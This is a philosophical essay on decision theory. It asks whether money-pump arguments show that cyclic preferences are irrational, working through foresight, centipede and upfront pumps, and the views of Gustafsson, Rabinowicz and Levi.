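An agent can be better off for refusing a trade she prefers, so if every such refusal counted as a loss, sensible people would often lose. Suppose the colleague who cares first about rank, so that A ≻ B ≻ C, holds C. The dean offers her B and tells her that if she refuses, he will offer her A instead. She refuses B, though she prefers it to C, and gets A, the full professorship.

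Falling short is more serious. An agent falls short when she ends with one outcome although some plan open to her from the start led to another that she prefers. Exploitation is a special case. The candidate who pays in the upfront pump falls short because she ends with A− when she could have kept A for free. But an agent can also fall short without paying anybody.

The colleague always gets the best outcome available to her if the series of offers is finite, she knows all of it and she uses backward induction. At the last offer, she takes the better of two outcomes. At the offer before it, she compares the best outcome she can reach by accepting with the best she can reach by refusing. Whichever she prefers is the best of everything still open to her, and the same holds at each earlier offer back to the first. This reasoning depends on transitivity, because the outcome she prefers must also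 be better than everything the other one is better than. If preferences are cyclic, it may not be.

### The cost in a series of two offers

The shortest series in which the candidate gives something up has two offers, C for A and then B for C, and a refusal ends it. She refuses C and keeps A, because she predicts that she would trade C for B. She had three plans to choose from:

| Plan | She ends with | How she compares it with A |
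|---|---|---|
| Refuse C | A | |
| Accept C, then refuse B | C | She prefers C |
| Accept C, then accept B | B | She prefers A |

She could have had C by trading once and stopping. The dean would have let her do so without charge. Only the choice she would make later deters her. She would even pay him a small sum to withdraw the second offer, since she would then finish with C−, which she prefers to A. The colleague would never pay to receive fewer offers, because she can refuse the ones she dislikes.

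Refusing the trade looks like a cost. The candidate recognises C as an improvement but cannot get it because of the structure of her preferences.

The critic can answer that, whatever she did, she could have had an outcome she preferred. If she keeps A, she could have had C. If she ends with C, she could have had B, and if she ends with B, she could have had A. The complaint that a better outcome was available therefore gives no reason to criticise her for keeping A. At most it counts against her having such preferences. In that case it repeats the argument of Davidson and his co-authors that she can make no satisfactory choice among the three contracts, and the dean's offers add nothing to it. It also has the same weakness, because A may be perfectly worth choosing from the three if her cycle is benign. The uncovered-choice rule, for example, permits all of them.

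### A centipede for intransitive preferrers

In 2001, Rabinowicz described a series of offers for which this answer is much less comfortable. He called it the Centipede for an Intransitive Preferrer. Write A+ for the full professorship with a little extra money, say $100. The candidate's preferences are

A+ ≻ A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A+.

Her rule for comparing contracts yields this cycle. The assistant professorship pays $1,000 more than A, so in the first year it brings her $900 more than A+. That is still above her $750 threshold, so she prefers C.

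She holds A. The dean offers her B for A, then C for B, then A+ for C, and stops as soon as she refuses. Each trade would now move her one step down the circle.

| Offer | If she refuses, she ends with | If she accepts, she ends with | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: A+ for C | C | A+ | Refuse |
| 2: C for B | B | C | Refuse |
| 1: B for A | A | B | Refuse |

She knows the full series of trades, refuses the first, and keeps A. If she had accepted all three, she would have ended up with the same professorship and an extra $100 from the dean.

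Here she has not missed a trade she prefers, because each of the three trades, taken singly, is bad by her standards. A myopic candidate would also refuse B for A, so looking ahead neither causes nor prevents the shortfall. The critic also cannot attribute the shortfall to excessive trust in her later rationality, since the problem is BI-terminating. The colleague, who would prefer A+ to C at the last offer, would accept all three and collect the $100.

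The dean can add only a limited amount. If he added $300 instead of $100, C would bring the candidate only $700 more than A+, and she would prefer A+ for its rank. She would then accept all three offers and gain. But he can get around this limit with a longer series, much as he did in the version of the upfront pump that costs more than a million dollars. He offers B with one cent added, then C with two cents, then A with three, and so on around the circle. She likes each offer less than the one before, so she refuses the first. If she had accepted about a hundred million offers, she would have had her professorship and a million dollars.

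The critic can still point out that, for every outcome in the centipede, there is another that she prefers. She prefers C even to A+. But if she could pick directly from all four contracts, the uncovered-choice rule would permit A+, B and C and forbid only A, because she prefers A+ to A and presumably also to B, the only contract here that she likes less than A. The centipede leaves her with A, whereas the series of two offers left her with a contract that the rule permitted.

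### Whether somebody must profit

Rabinowicz called the candidate's behaviour in the centipede self-defeating and found the case in some ways more striking than the repeated-offers pump. By 2020, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz were more guarded, allowing that forgoing a sure benefit may be problematic but saying that it does not make an agent vulnerable to exploitation. They describe the upfront pump as a reversed centipede, with a cost for accepting the first trade instead of a benefit at the end.

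The five series compare as follows.

| Series | She ends with | Trade she prefers but refuses | Preferred outcomes open to her | Exploited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pump | C | B for C | B | No |
| Two offers | A | C for A | C | No |
| Centipede | A | None | A+, C | No |
| Repeated-offers pump | A− | None | A, C | Yes |
| Upfront pump | A− | None | A, C | Yes |

In both the centipede and the upfront pump, the candidate ends up with a contract she could have had along with more money. The cases differ in what she held at the start, which raises the question of why that should decide whether her preferences are irrational. Any payment, however small, is enough for the argument, so a candidate fails the test if she pays one cent to keep what she has but passes if she turns down a million dollars.

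Exploitation differs from refusing a fair trade partly because it gives someone else a gain for nothing, which Gustafsson considers a separate worry. The dean can come back tomorrow and take another cent, and he can go on until she has nothing. When she turns down his $100, he is no richer than if he had stayed away. This difference explains why exploitation is dangerous, but it does less to explain why only exploitation should be a sign of irrationality.

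In *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* (2014), Rabinowicz had described such arguments more broadly, as purporting to show that someone will act to her guaranteed disadvantage. He treated the clever bookie who exploits her as a dramatic way of putting this. If disadvantage is what matters, the argument doesn't need the bookie, and the question is whether a missed gain is a disadvantage in the relevant sense.

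### Cantwell's three-way pump

John Cantwell's three-way pump is a good test because it establishes only that the candidate falls short. Whichever of the three pairs she picks, she then takes the contract with the small loss.

| Pair she picks | She takes | Where she could have had the same contract with nothing lost |
|---|---|---|
| A− or B | A− | In the pair C− or A |
| B− or C | B− | In the pair A− or B |
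| C− or A | C− | In the pair B− or C |

She can't avoid a loss by backward induction, since every pair ends in the same kind of loss. The colleague picks the pair that contains A, takes A and loses nothing.

If it were irrational to end up with a worse version of a contract one could have had, the dispute about foresight would be over. The argument would not need a persistent dean, and nobody would have to settle whether an agent may trust herself after a lapse. Gustafsson remarks that money pumps would then be much easier to build. But he rejects this shortcut, partly because the exploiter may have to give up B or C to collect his fee. He also thinks it would count people with unobjectionable preferences as irrational.

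### Endless offers

He has in mind people who simply like money. Suppose one of them holds A, and the dean offers to swap it for A+, then for A with still more money, and so on without end. She may stop after any trade and keep what she has. If she never stops, she must return all the added money and pay a little extra, leaving her with A−.

Whatever she does, she could have done better. If she stops after a thousand trades, she could have had more by stopping after a thousand and one, and if she never stops, she could have had more by stopping at any point. Gustafsson notes that the same thing happens without a sequence of trades, when infinitely many options are available at once and each is worse than another. For example, if someone promises to pay her whatever whole number of dollars she names, she could always have named a larger one. Nobody thinks it irrational to prefer more money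 to less, so doing worse than she could have can't by itself be a sign of irrationality.

The comparison supports exploitation as the better test only if the woman can avoid being exploited. Gustafsson argues that she can. Suppose she were rationally required to accept every offer. At the first offer, she would foresee that accepting leads to A−, and since she prefers A, she should refuse. So she can't be rationally required to accept them all. To show that accepting them all isn't even rationally permitted, he adds a cautious form of backward induction, which rules out a choice if one of the outcomes it could rationally lead to is worse than every outcome the alternative could rationally lead to. He tentatively suggests that she should keep A, because any other stopping point would be arbitrary and she would see no reason to stop there when she reached it.

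Following that advice requires a large sacrifice, and some philosophers reject the result. Gustafsson reports that Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne claimed in 2004 that an agent who can neither bind herself to a plan nor influence her later choices must accept every offer and end with A−. If they were right, a blameless person would be rationally required to pay for what she could have kept, and being exploited would be no better a test of irrationality than falling short.

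Even if Gustafsson is right about the endless offers, they refute only an unrestricted principle. A defender of the money pump could say that falling short is a sign of irrationality when the series is finite, the agent knows all of it and nothing depends on chance. By that standard, the woman who likes money would show no sign of irrationality, and neither would the colleague, who never falls short in such a series, but the candidate would show it several times over.

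The critic will reply that the restriction is arbitrary. We excuse the woman because every outcome open to her is worse than another, and the same is true of the candidate when she faces a full cycle, so the excuse should apply to both. I think this reply works for the series of two offers but less well for the centipede. Under the uncovered-choice rule, the woman has no permissible outcome, since each sum is beaten by a larger one that also beats everything below it. The candidate has three permissible outcomes but ends with the fourth, which is impermissible. Moreover, anyone who likes money would be in the woman's position, whereas the colleague can face the candidate's three offers and come out $100 ahead.

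But this version of the argument requires the defender to use the uncovered-choice rule, or something like it, to determine which shortfalls are excusable. This involves him in a dispute that he could avoid with the original money pump.

In arguing that rational preferences have no gaps, Gustafsson does accept one principle on which an agent can be irrational even when no exploiter profits from her choices. Suppose she can either take A now or move on to a choice between A− and B. He holds, citing John Broome, that it is irrational to move on and then take A−, even if declining all trades would have left her with B. The principle covers neither the centipede nor the three-way pump, since in both the agent can get the better version of the contract only through a further choice.

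Cubitt and Sugden (2001), in *On money pumps*, also treat safety and gain separately. They define invulnerability to money pumps and a further requirement, maximal opportunism, and show that behaviour can meet both while satisfying none of the usual consistency assumptions. To derive choices that fit a single ranking of the options, they have to add two more conditions to maximal opportunism. So a defender who appeals to missed gains instead of exploitation should not expect that change alone to establish transitivity.

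### Honest traders

So far, the candidate has known every offer in advance. Most people who propose a trade don't say what they will offer next, and many have no further plans. Suppose another university offers her an assistant professorship on the terms of contract C. If no other offer follows, she should take it. But if somebody later offers her B for C, and that is the last offer, she will take B and wish she had kept A.

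She can't use backward induction, because she doesn't know where the series ends. If she thinks the second offer has a 50% chance of coming, accepting gives her an even chance of ending up with C or B, and refusing gives her A. Her preferences among the three contracts don't determine whether she prefers that gamble to A. If she is cautious, she turns down an honest trade that both parties wanted.

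The colleague lacks the same information, but it matters less to her. Once she has accepted a contract she prefers, later offers can't leave her with a worse one, because she can refuse any worse contract and will want to. The candidate, however, has to be wary of an offer of B because she would want to accept it.

One answer is that a loss due to missing information doesn't count against anyone's preferences. That condition protected the candidate when the dean knew more than she did, and it would be odd to drop it now. Gustafsson also could not easily use the losses her caution causes. Derek Parfit objected that cyclic preferences may also have good effects, and Gustafsson replies that his own argument doesn't concern whether they are useful. By the same reasoning, showing that they are inconvenient doesn't support his argument. Sobel might add that the missed deal is a misfortune and not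 her fault. The deals she misses by being wary of honest traders therefore give her a reason to wish for different preferences, which is a weaker claim than that her preferences are irrational.

### Whether she still has the preferences

Someone who watches the candidate refuse to trade A for C may doubt that she prefers C to A. If she doesn't, she has no cyclic preferences for the foresight objection to defend. According to Gustafsson, Sven Ove Hansson suggested in 1993 that an agent's preferences can change when new options appear. But the candidate knows both offers from the start, so no new option appears.

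Her existing preferences explain the refusal, and with different ones she would have traded. If she preferred C to B, she would accept only the first offer, and if she preferred B to A, she would accept both.

Her preference for C over A, however, makes no difference in this series. The colleague, who prefers A to C, also refuses the first offer, so nobody could tell the two women apart from these two offers alone. The preference does matter when the dean offers only C, which the candidate accepts and the colleague refuses. In the standard pump, the candidate trades once and the colleague keeps A. In the centipede, the candidate's preference for C over A+ costs her $100, although she never reaches the offer where she would act on it.

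Rabinowicz's account of preference fits this behaviour. To prefer C to A is to judge that C, and not A, would be worthy of choice if one had to choose between just those two. The agent makes this judgement now, although the choice is hypothetical. If an offer of B will follow, her first decision is not a choice between just C and A, so she can refuse C without acting against her judgement. Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two things in a certain way when one compares them, which also allows the refusal.

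Some preferences are even further removed from action. Gustafsson discusses a traveller who would rather stay at home than go to Rome, and would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering. But if his only options are mountaineering and staying at home, he would rather go mountaineering, because staying would be cowardly. Suppose he also prefers mountaineering to the outcome in which he stays at home and Rome was the only alternative. No one could offer him a choice between these two, since once mountaineering is on offer, Rome is no longer the only alternative to staying at home. Gustafsson calls such a preference non-practical. The candidate's preference for C is practical, because the dean could offer her C and then make no further offers.

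An agent who refused every trade would be harder to understand than the candidate, who refuses selectively, depending on what she expects to follow. Such an agent might insist that she preferred C to A, but she would escape the dean only because her preferences no longer affected what she did. Levy describes the longstanding objections to the money pump as ways of avoiding the threat of exploitation without resolving the irrationality behind it. That description fits the candidate if her cycle is irrational, but her refusals don't show that it is.

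Rabinowicz's account also bears on whether she loses anything by refusing. If her preference for C over A concerns only a choice between those two, she doesn't violate it by ending up with A when B was also available. That undermines the complaint about the series of two offers. It doesn't answer the centipede unless someone can explain why the presence of B and C should make her content with A when she could have had A and $100.

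## Whether foresight must protect an agent in every sequence of offers

Foresight keeps the candidate out of the standard pump, but it leads her to pay in the upfront pump. Whether this defeats the foresight objection depends on what its defenders want to prove. On a modest reading, they claim only that the standard pump doesn't show that cyclic preferences are irrational, because a candidate who looks ahead never completes the cycle of trades. On an ambitious reading, they claim that no sequence of offers can exploit someone with cyclic preferences who knows the sequence in advance and thinks it through.

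### One pump or every pump

On its modest reading, the foresight objection claims only that the standard money pump fails, and Gustafsson and Rabinowicz agree that it does. A critic who holds this view can even accept Levy's complaint that the usual objections remove the exploitation but not the irrationality, because the critic can deny that this pump shows cyclic preferences to be irrational without claiming that they are rational.

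The ambitious reading of the objection is that foresight protects an agent in every sequence of offers, so one counterexample refutes it. Rabinowicz states the modern view in this form, claiming that an agent with cyclic preferences who shows foresight cannot be pumped. The repeated-offers pump is a counterexample if the agent may still trust herself to choose rationally after an irrational choice, and the upfront pump is a counterexample under weaker assumptions. A critic can save the ambitious reading only by using "foresight" to mean something other than backward induction, such as self-regulation or resolute choice.

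Cubitt and Sugden found that behaviour can break all the standard consistency assumptions and still be invulnerable to money pumps. This gives the ambitious reading less support than it might seem to, because a candidate who has cyclic preferences and predicts her own later choices may not behave in one of the ways they showed to be safe.

The pumps that work even against agents who use backward induction support the claim that people with intransitive preferences can be exploited, but not the claim that they are irrational, which Mongin notes critics have also disputed. Someone who accepts that foresight does not protect an agent in every sequence of offers can still ask why a sequence the agent may never face should count against her preferences.

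### Gustafsson's two premises

Gustafsson answers with two principles. The first, the Principle of Unexploitability, applies to an agent who knows what offers are coming. Suppose that only one of her plans amounts to walking away from all the exploiter's offers, and that it leaves her with X. If another plan leaves her with X and a loss, and she prefers X without the loss, then it is irrational for her to follow that other plan. In the upfront pump, the candidate could walk away by refusing three times, but she pays at the first offer.

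Gustafsson also argues that reason requires her to pay. If she pays, she violates the Principle of Unexploitability, and if she refuses, she makes a choice that backward induction forbids. He intends this result, though it may look inconsistent. Her preferences make some failure of rationality unavoidable over the three offers.

One could object to the two standards instead. Gustafsson discusses Thoma's 2020 objection to money-pump arguments that combine backward induction with a stronger principle about whole plans. Thoma argues that the two rest on different ideas of what an agent is trying to achieve. Backward induction makes sense if the agent aims at each moment for the outcome she then most prefers among those still open, while a principle about whole plans makes sense if her preferences among the outcomes open at the start fix her aims permanently. Gustafsson replies that an agent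 can accept both standards, since they never conflict for anyone who conforms to expected utility theory. The colleague who cares first about rank, for instance, meets both when she refuses all three offers. If the standards conflict only for people like the candidate, Gustafsson sees no reason to give up either one.

The second premise, the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, is that if a combination of preferences would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, then that combination is irrational in every situation. So the candidate's cyclic preferences are irrational outside the dean's office too, even if she never meets anyone who wants to exploit them.

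### Why the odds do not matter

Most traders do not announce in advance a plan to come back after a refusal, and hardly anyone asks to be paid for withdrawing offers he has not yet made. Richard Pettigrew has objected that an agent may think she is unlikely ever to face such a scheme. If she thinks she has a one in a million chance of meeting a dean who takes $60, her expected loss is less than a hundredth of a cent, and it would be silly to change her preferences to avoid that.

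This would be a good reply to an argument about expected losses, but Gustafsson argues that there is no such thing as rational luck. He compares it with moral luck, the idea that someone can be more to blame because of how things happened to turn out. Suppose two candidates have the same cyclic preferences, but only one works for an honest dean. If only the other were irrational, she could become rational by changing universities, without changing her preferences.

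The second premise is about whether a situation forces an agent to act irrationally, so it doesn't rule out every preference that could lose her money. If an eccentric fined everyone whose preferences are transitive, the colleague would lose money, but she wouldn't violate any requirement of rationality, because she has no plan that would let her keep it.

The situation does have to be possible, however, and Gustafsson considers a cycle for which this is in doubt. Many people prefer world A, which has a large number of very happy people, to world B, which is much bigger but where everyone's life is barely worth living. They prefer B to world C, which contains the same people as B but has less well-being overall, with the original group from A very happy and the rest slightly worse off than in B. And they prefer C to A, since C only adds people whose lives are worth living. On one philosophical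 view, a person could have come into existence only through her actual causal history. The additional people could then not exist in two different outcomes of the same series of choices, so the money pump would be impossible. Gustafsson rejects this view, comparing it with the claim that there is only one way in which a person could die, which he thinks nobody should accept.

Comparing the two candidates gives us a reason to judge their preferences alike, but we could do that by calling both sets of preferences rational and saying that one woman was unlucky in her dean. The argument that both sets are irrational therefore depends mainly on the first premise, that the unlucky candidate does something irrational when she pays.

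### What she can secure at the first offer

According to Isaac Levi, the candidate never chooses irrationally. At the first offer in the upfront pump, she can pay or refuse. She can't choose then to refuse all three offers, because she can only predict her later choices. In *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, Rabinowicz explains how Levi applied this reasoning to the repeated-offers pump. Someone who accepts a package of bets that is certain to lose could have declined the whole package at that moment. The candidate never has a comparable option, so in Levi's view the dean merely taxes her for her preferences.

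Gustafsson calls a sequence of choices securable if the agent can ensure it from the start. He accepts that the candidate cannot secure A, but his first premise requires only that the plan to refuse every offer be available, meaning that she can follow it intentionally. The only thing stopping her is that she would rather accept the later offers. Citing Steele, he also replies that her cyclic preferences prevent her from securing A, so those preferences are at fault rather than her choice to pay.

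Levi had anticipated something like this. He granted that she would escape the tax without the cycle, but he compared giving up the cycle for that reason to the fox deciding that the grapes he can't reach are sour. He thought that whether to adapt one's preferences to one's circumstances is a practical question that minimal rationality does not settle. "Why should we mandate sour grapes?" he asked. A smoker would also save money if he lost his taste for cigarettes, but the tobacco tax doesn't make that taste irrational.

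But the smoker gets cigarettes for his money, while the candidate gets the contract she already had and protection from a trade she would freely make. It is therefore hard to regard her payment as the ordinary price of an unusual taste. This gives Gustafsson's reply more force than the bare observation that the cycle causes the loss, though it doesn't prove that she is irrational.

Levi considered cyclic preferences irrational, but he objected to using the money pump to show it. His own argument was that a person with such preferences cannot choose satisfactorily from all three options at once. Rabinowicz rejects this argument in the case of benign cycles.

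Rabinowicz replied to Levi by altering the pump. In his version, the candidate could decide at the start how to respond to the whole series and would carry out that decision, but she instead takes each offer as it comes. Refusing every offer is now an option she has and neglects, just as the person with the package of bets neglects the option of declining it. This answers Levi's complaint, but it also allows the defender of cyclic preferences to reply that the candidate can escape the pump by deciding on all the offers together, without changing any of her preferences.

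### The man who expects to be brainwashed

Rabinowicz thinks that foresight fails to protect the candidate but that her preferences may still be rational. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, he argues that we should ask both how well a belief or preference serves the person who has it and whether she has good grounds for it. The answers can differ, as he shows with a man who expects to be brainwashed.

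Suppose the man wonders whether a certain bridge is sound. He thinks there is a one-in-five chance that brainwashing will leave him only 50 per cent confident of it tomorrow. He also thinks that if this happens, the bridge will still be 75 per cent likely to be sound. He therefore violates Reflection, like the woman in Maher's example who may get drunk. A bookmaker announces three bets, with numbers that Rabinowicz takes from David Christensen:

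- **First bet, today:** the man pays 1 unit and receives 5 if he is brainwashed.
- **Second bet, today:** he pays 15 and receives 20 if the bridge is sound. If he is not brainwashed, he gets his 15 back and the bet is off.
- **Third bet, tomorrow, only if he is brainwashed:** he receives 10 and must pay 20 if the bridge is sound.

He finds each bet fair when the bookmaker offers it. A one-in-five chance of 5 is worth 1, and a 75 per cent chance of 20 is worth 15. Tomorrow, if he is brainwashed, he will think 10 is a fair payment for taking on the risk of having to pay 20. But if he takes every bet, he is certain to lose 1 unit.

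| | Not brainwashed | Brainwashed, bridge sound | Brainwashed, bridge unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | −1 | +4 | +4 |
| Second bet | 0 | +5 | −15 |
| Third bet | Not offered | −10 | +10 |
| Total | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The bookmaker is persistent, like the one in Skyrms's reply to Maher. If the man is brainwashed, the bookmaker will offer him the third bet tomorrow, whatever the man does today. By his current estimate, taking that bet would lose him 5 units on average, because he would receive 10 for a risk he now values at 15. Since the chance of brainwashing is one in five, he expects to lose 1 unit if he declines today's bets, the same amount he is certain to lose if he takes all three.

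The bookmaker breaks the tie by adding a small reward, say 0.1 units, for each bet the man accepts. Taking today's bets then improves his prospects by 0.2 units, so he takes them. He ends up losing 0.8 units if he isn't brainwashed and 0.7 if he is, and he knew in advance that he would lose.

He doesn't need backward induction to reach this decision because, as Rabinowicz pointed out in 2014, today's bets are worth taking whether or not he will accept tomorrow's. The candidate in the repeated-offers pump, by contrast, accepts the first trade only because she expects to make the other two. The claim that foresight cannot protect the agent is therefore better supported in his case than in hers.

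Yet his beliefs seem sensible. To satisfy Reflection, he would have to be only 50 per cent confident today that the bridge is sound, on the supposition that someone will brainwash him into that opinion, and so would be treating the brainwashing as evidence about the bridge. If he is right not to do this, a person can have good grounds for an attitude that exposes him to a sure loss. Rabinowicz suggests that the same may be true of cyclic preferences, since the candidate has reasons for each of her three comparisons. Only someone who thinks that attitudes are justified solely by their usefulness could dismiss those reasons because the dean can exploit her, and Rabinowicz considers that view too extreme.

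Gustafsson's first premise, taken literally, seems to imply that the man is irrational too. He knows what is coming and could keep his money by refusing every bet, but he follows a plan that is certain to lose money. Gustafsson could answer that his argument holds the agent's preferences fixed, whereas the man's view of the third bet changes overnight. But if the premise needs an exception for him, then knowingly paying for what one could keep is not always irrational. A defender of the money pump then has to explain why the exception doesn't also apply to the candidate.

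### Later selves with the same preferences

Magnus Jiborn and McClennen objected that the man, unlike the candidate, expects his judgement to deteriorate, and Rabinowicz conceded that this weakens the analogy.

Rabinowicz answers with the couple who paid to get their piano back, and with a similar case involving bets. The wife thinks that her husband may be too sceptical about the bridge, so she is 75 per cent confident that it is sound even supposing that he is only 50 per cent confident. The bookmaker sells her the first two bets and, if her husband is that sceptical, makes the third with him. Each spouse accepts only fair bets, but their joint account ends up down by 1 unit. We don't call either spouse irrational for failing to control the other's decisions, and Rabinowicz thinks we shouldn't call a person irrational for failing to control her own later decisions. He thinks that rationality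 applies to each decision when she makes it, so he rejects the kind of standard that Gustafsson's first premise sets for whole plans.

The spouses still disagree, as they did about the piano. Gillies proved in 1991, in a theorem that Rabinowicz cites, that if the members of a group decide separately and each obeys the laws of probability, someone can always construct a set of bets on which the group is certain to lose, unless the members all have the same degrees of belief. Agreement would therefore protect the family from such bets, but the candidate agrees with herself at every offer and still pays the dean, which suggests that the problem is the preferences her successive selves share.

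Rabinowicz's later account relies less on changes of mind. In 2014, he argued that all these schemes work only on people who decide about each offer separately, and that foresight is not enough to protect them. Deciding on all the offers together would protect them, but this is difficult when the offers are spread over time and may require more self-control than they have. He therefore reads the money pump as a conditional recommendation that if you are going to decide on offers one at a time, you had better not have cyclic preferences. His earlier paper, *Levi on money pumps and diachronic dutch books*, likewise concludes that such arguments do not establish that the constraints they support are rational in themselves.

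This gives the candidate a reason to avoid cyclic preferences but does not show that having them is irrational. It also makes Pettigrew's objection relevant again. A safeguard is worth adopting only if the danger is serious enough to justify what she would give up, so on Rabinowicz's reading the candidate may reasonably consider how often she is likely to meet a persistent dean.
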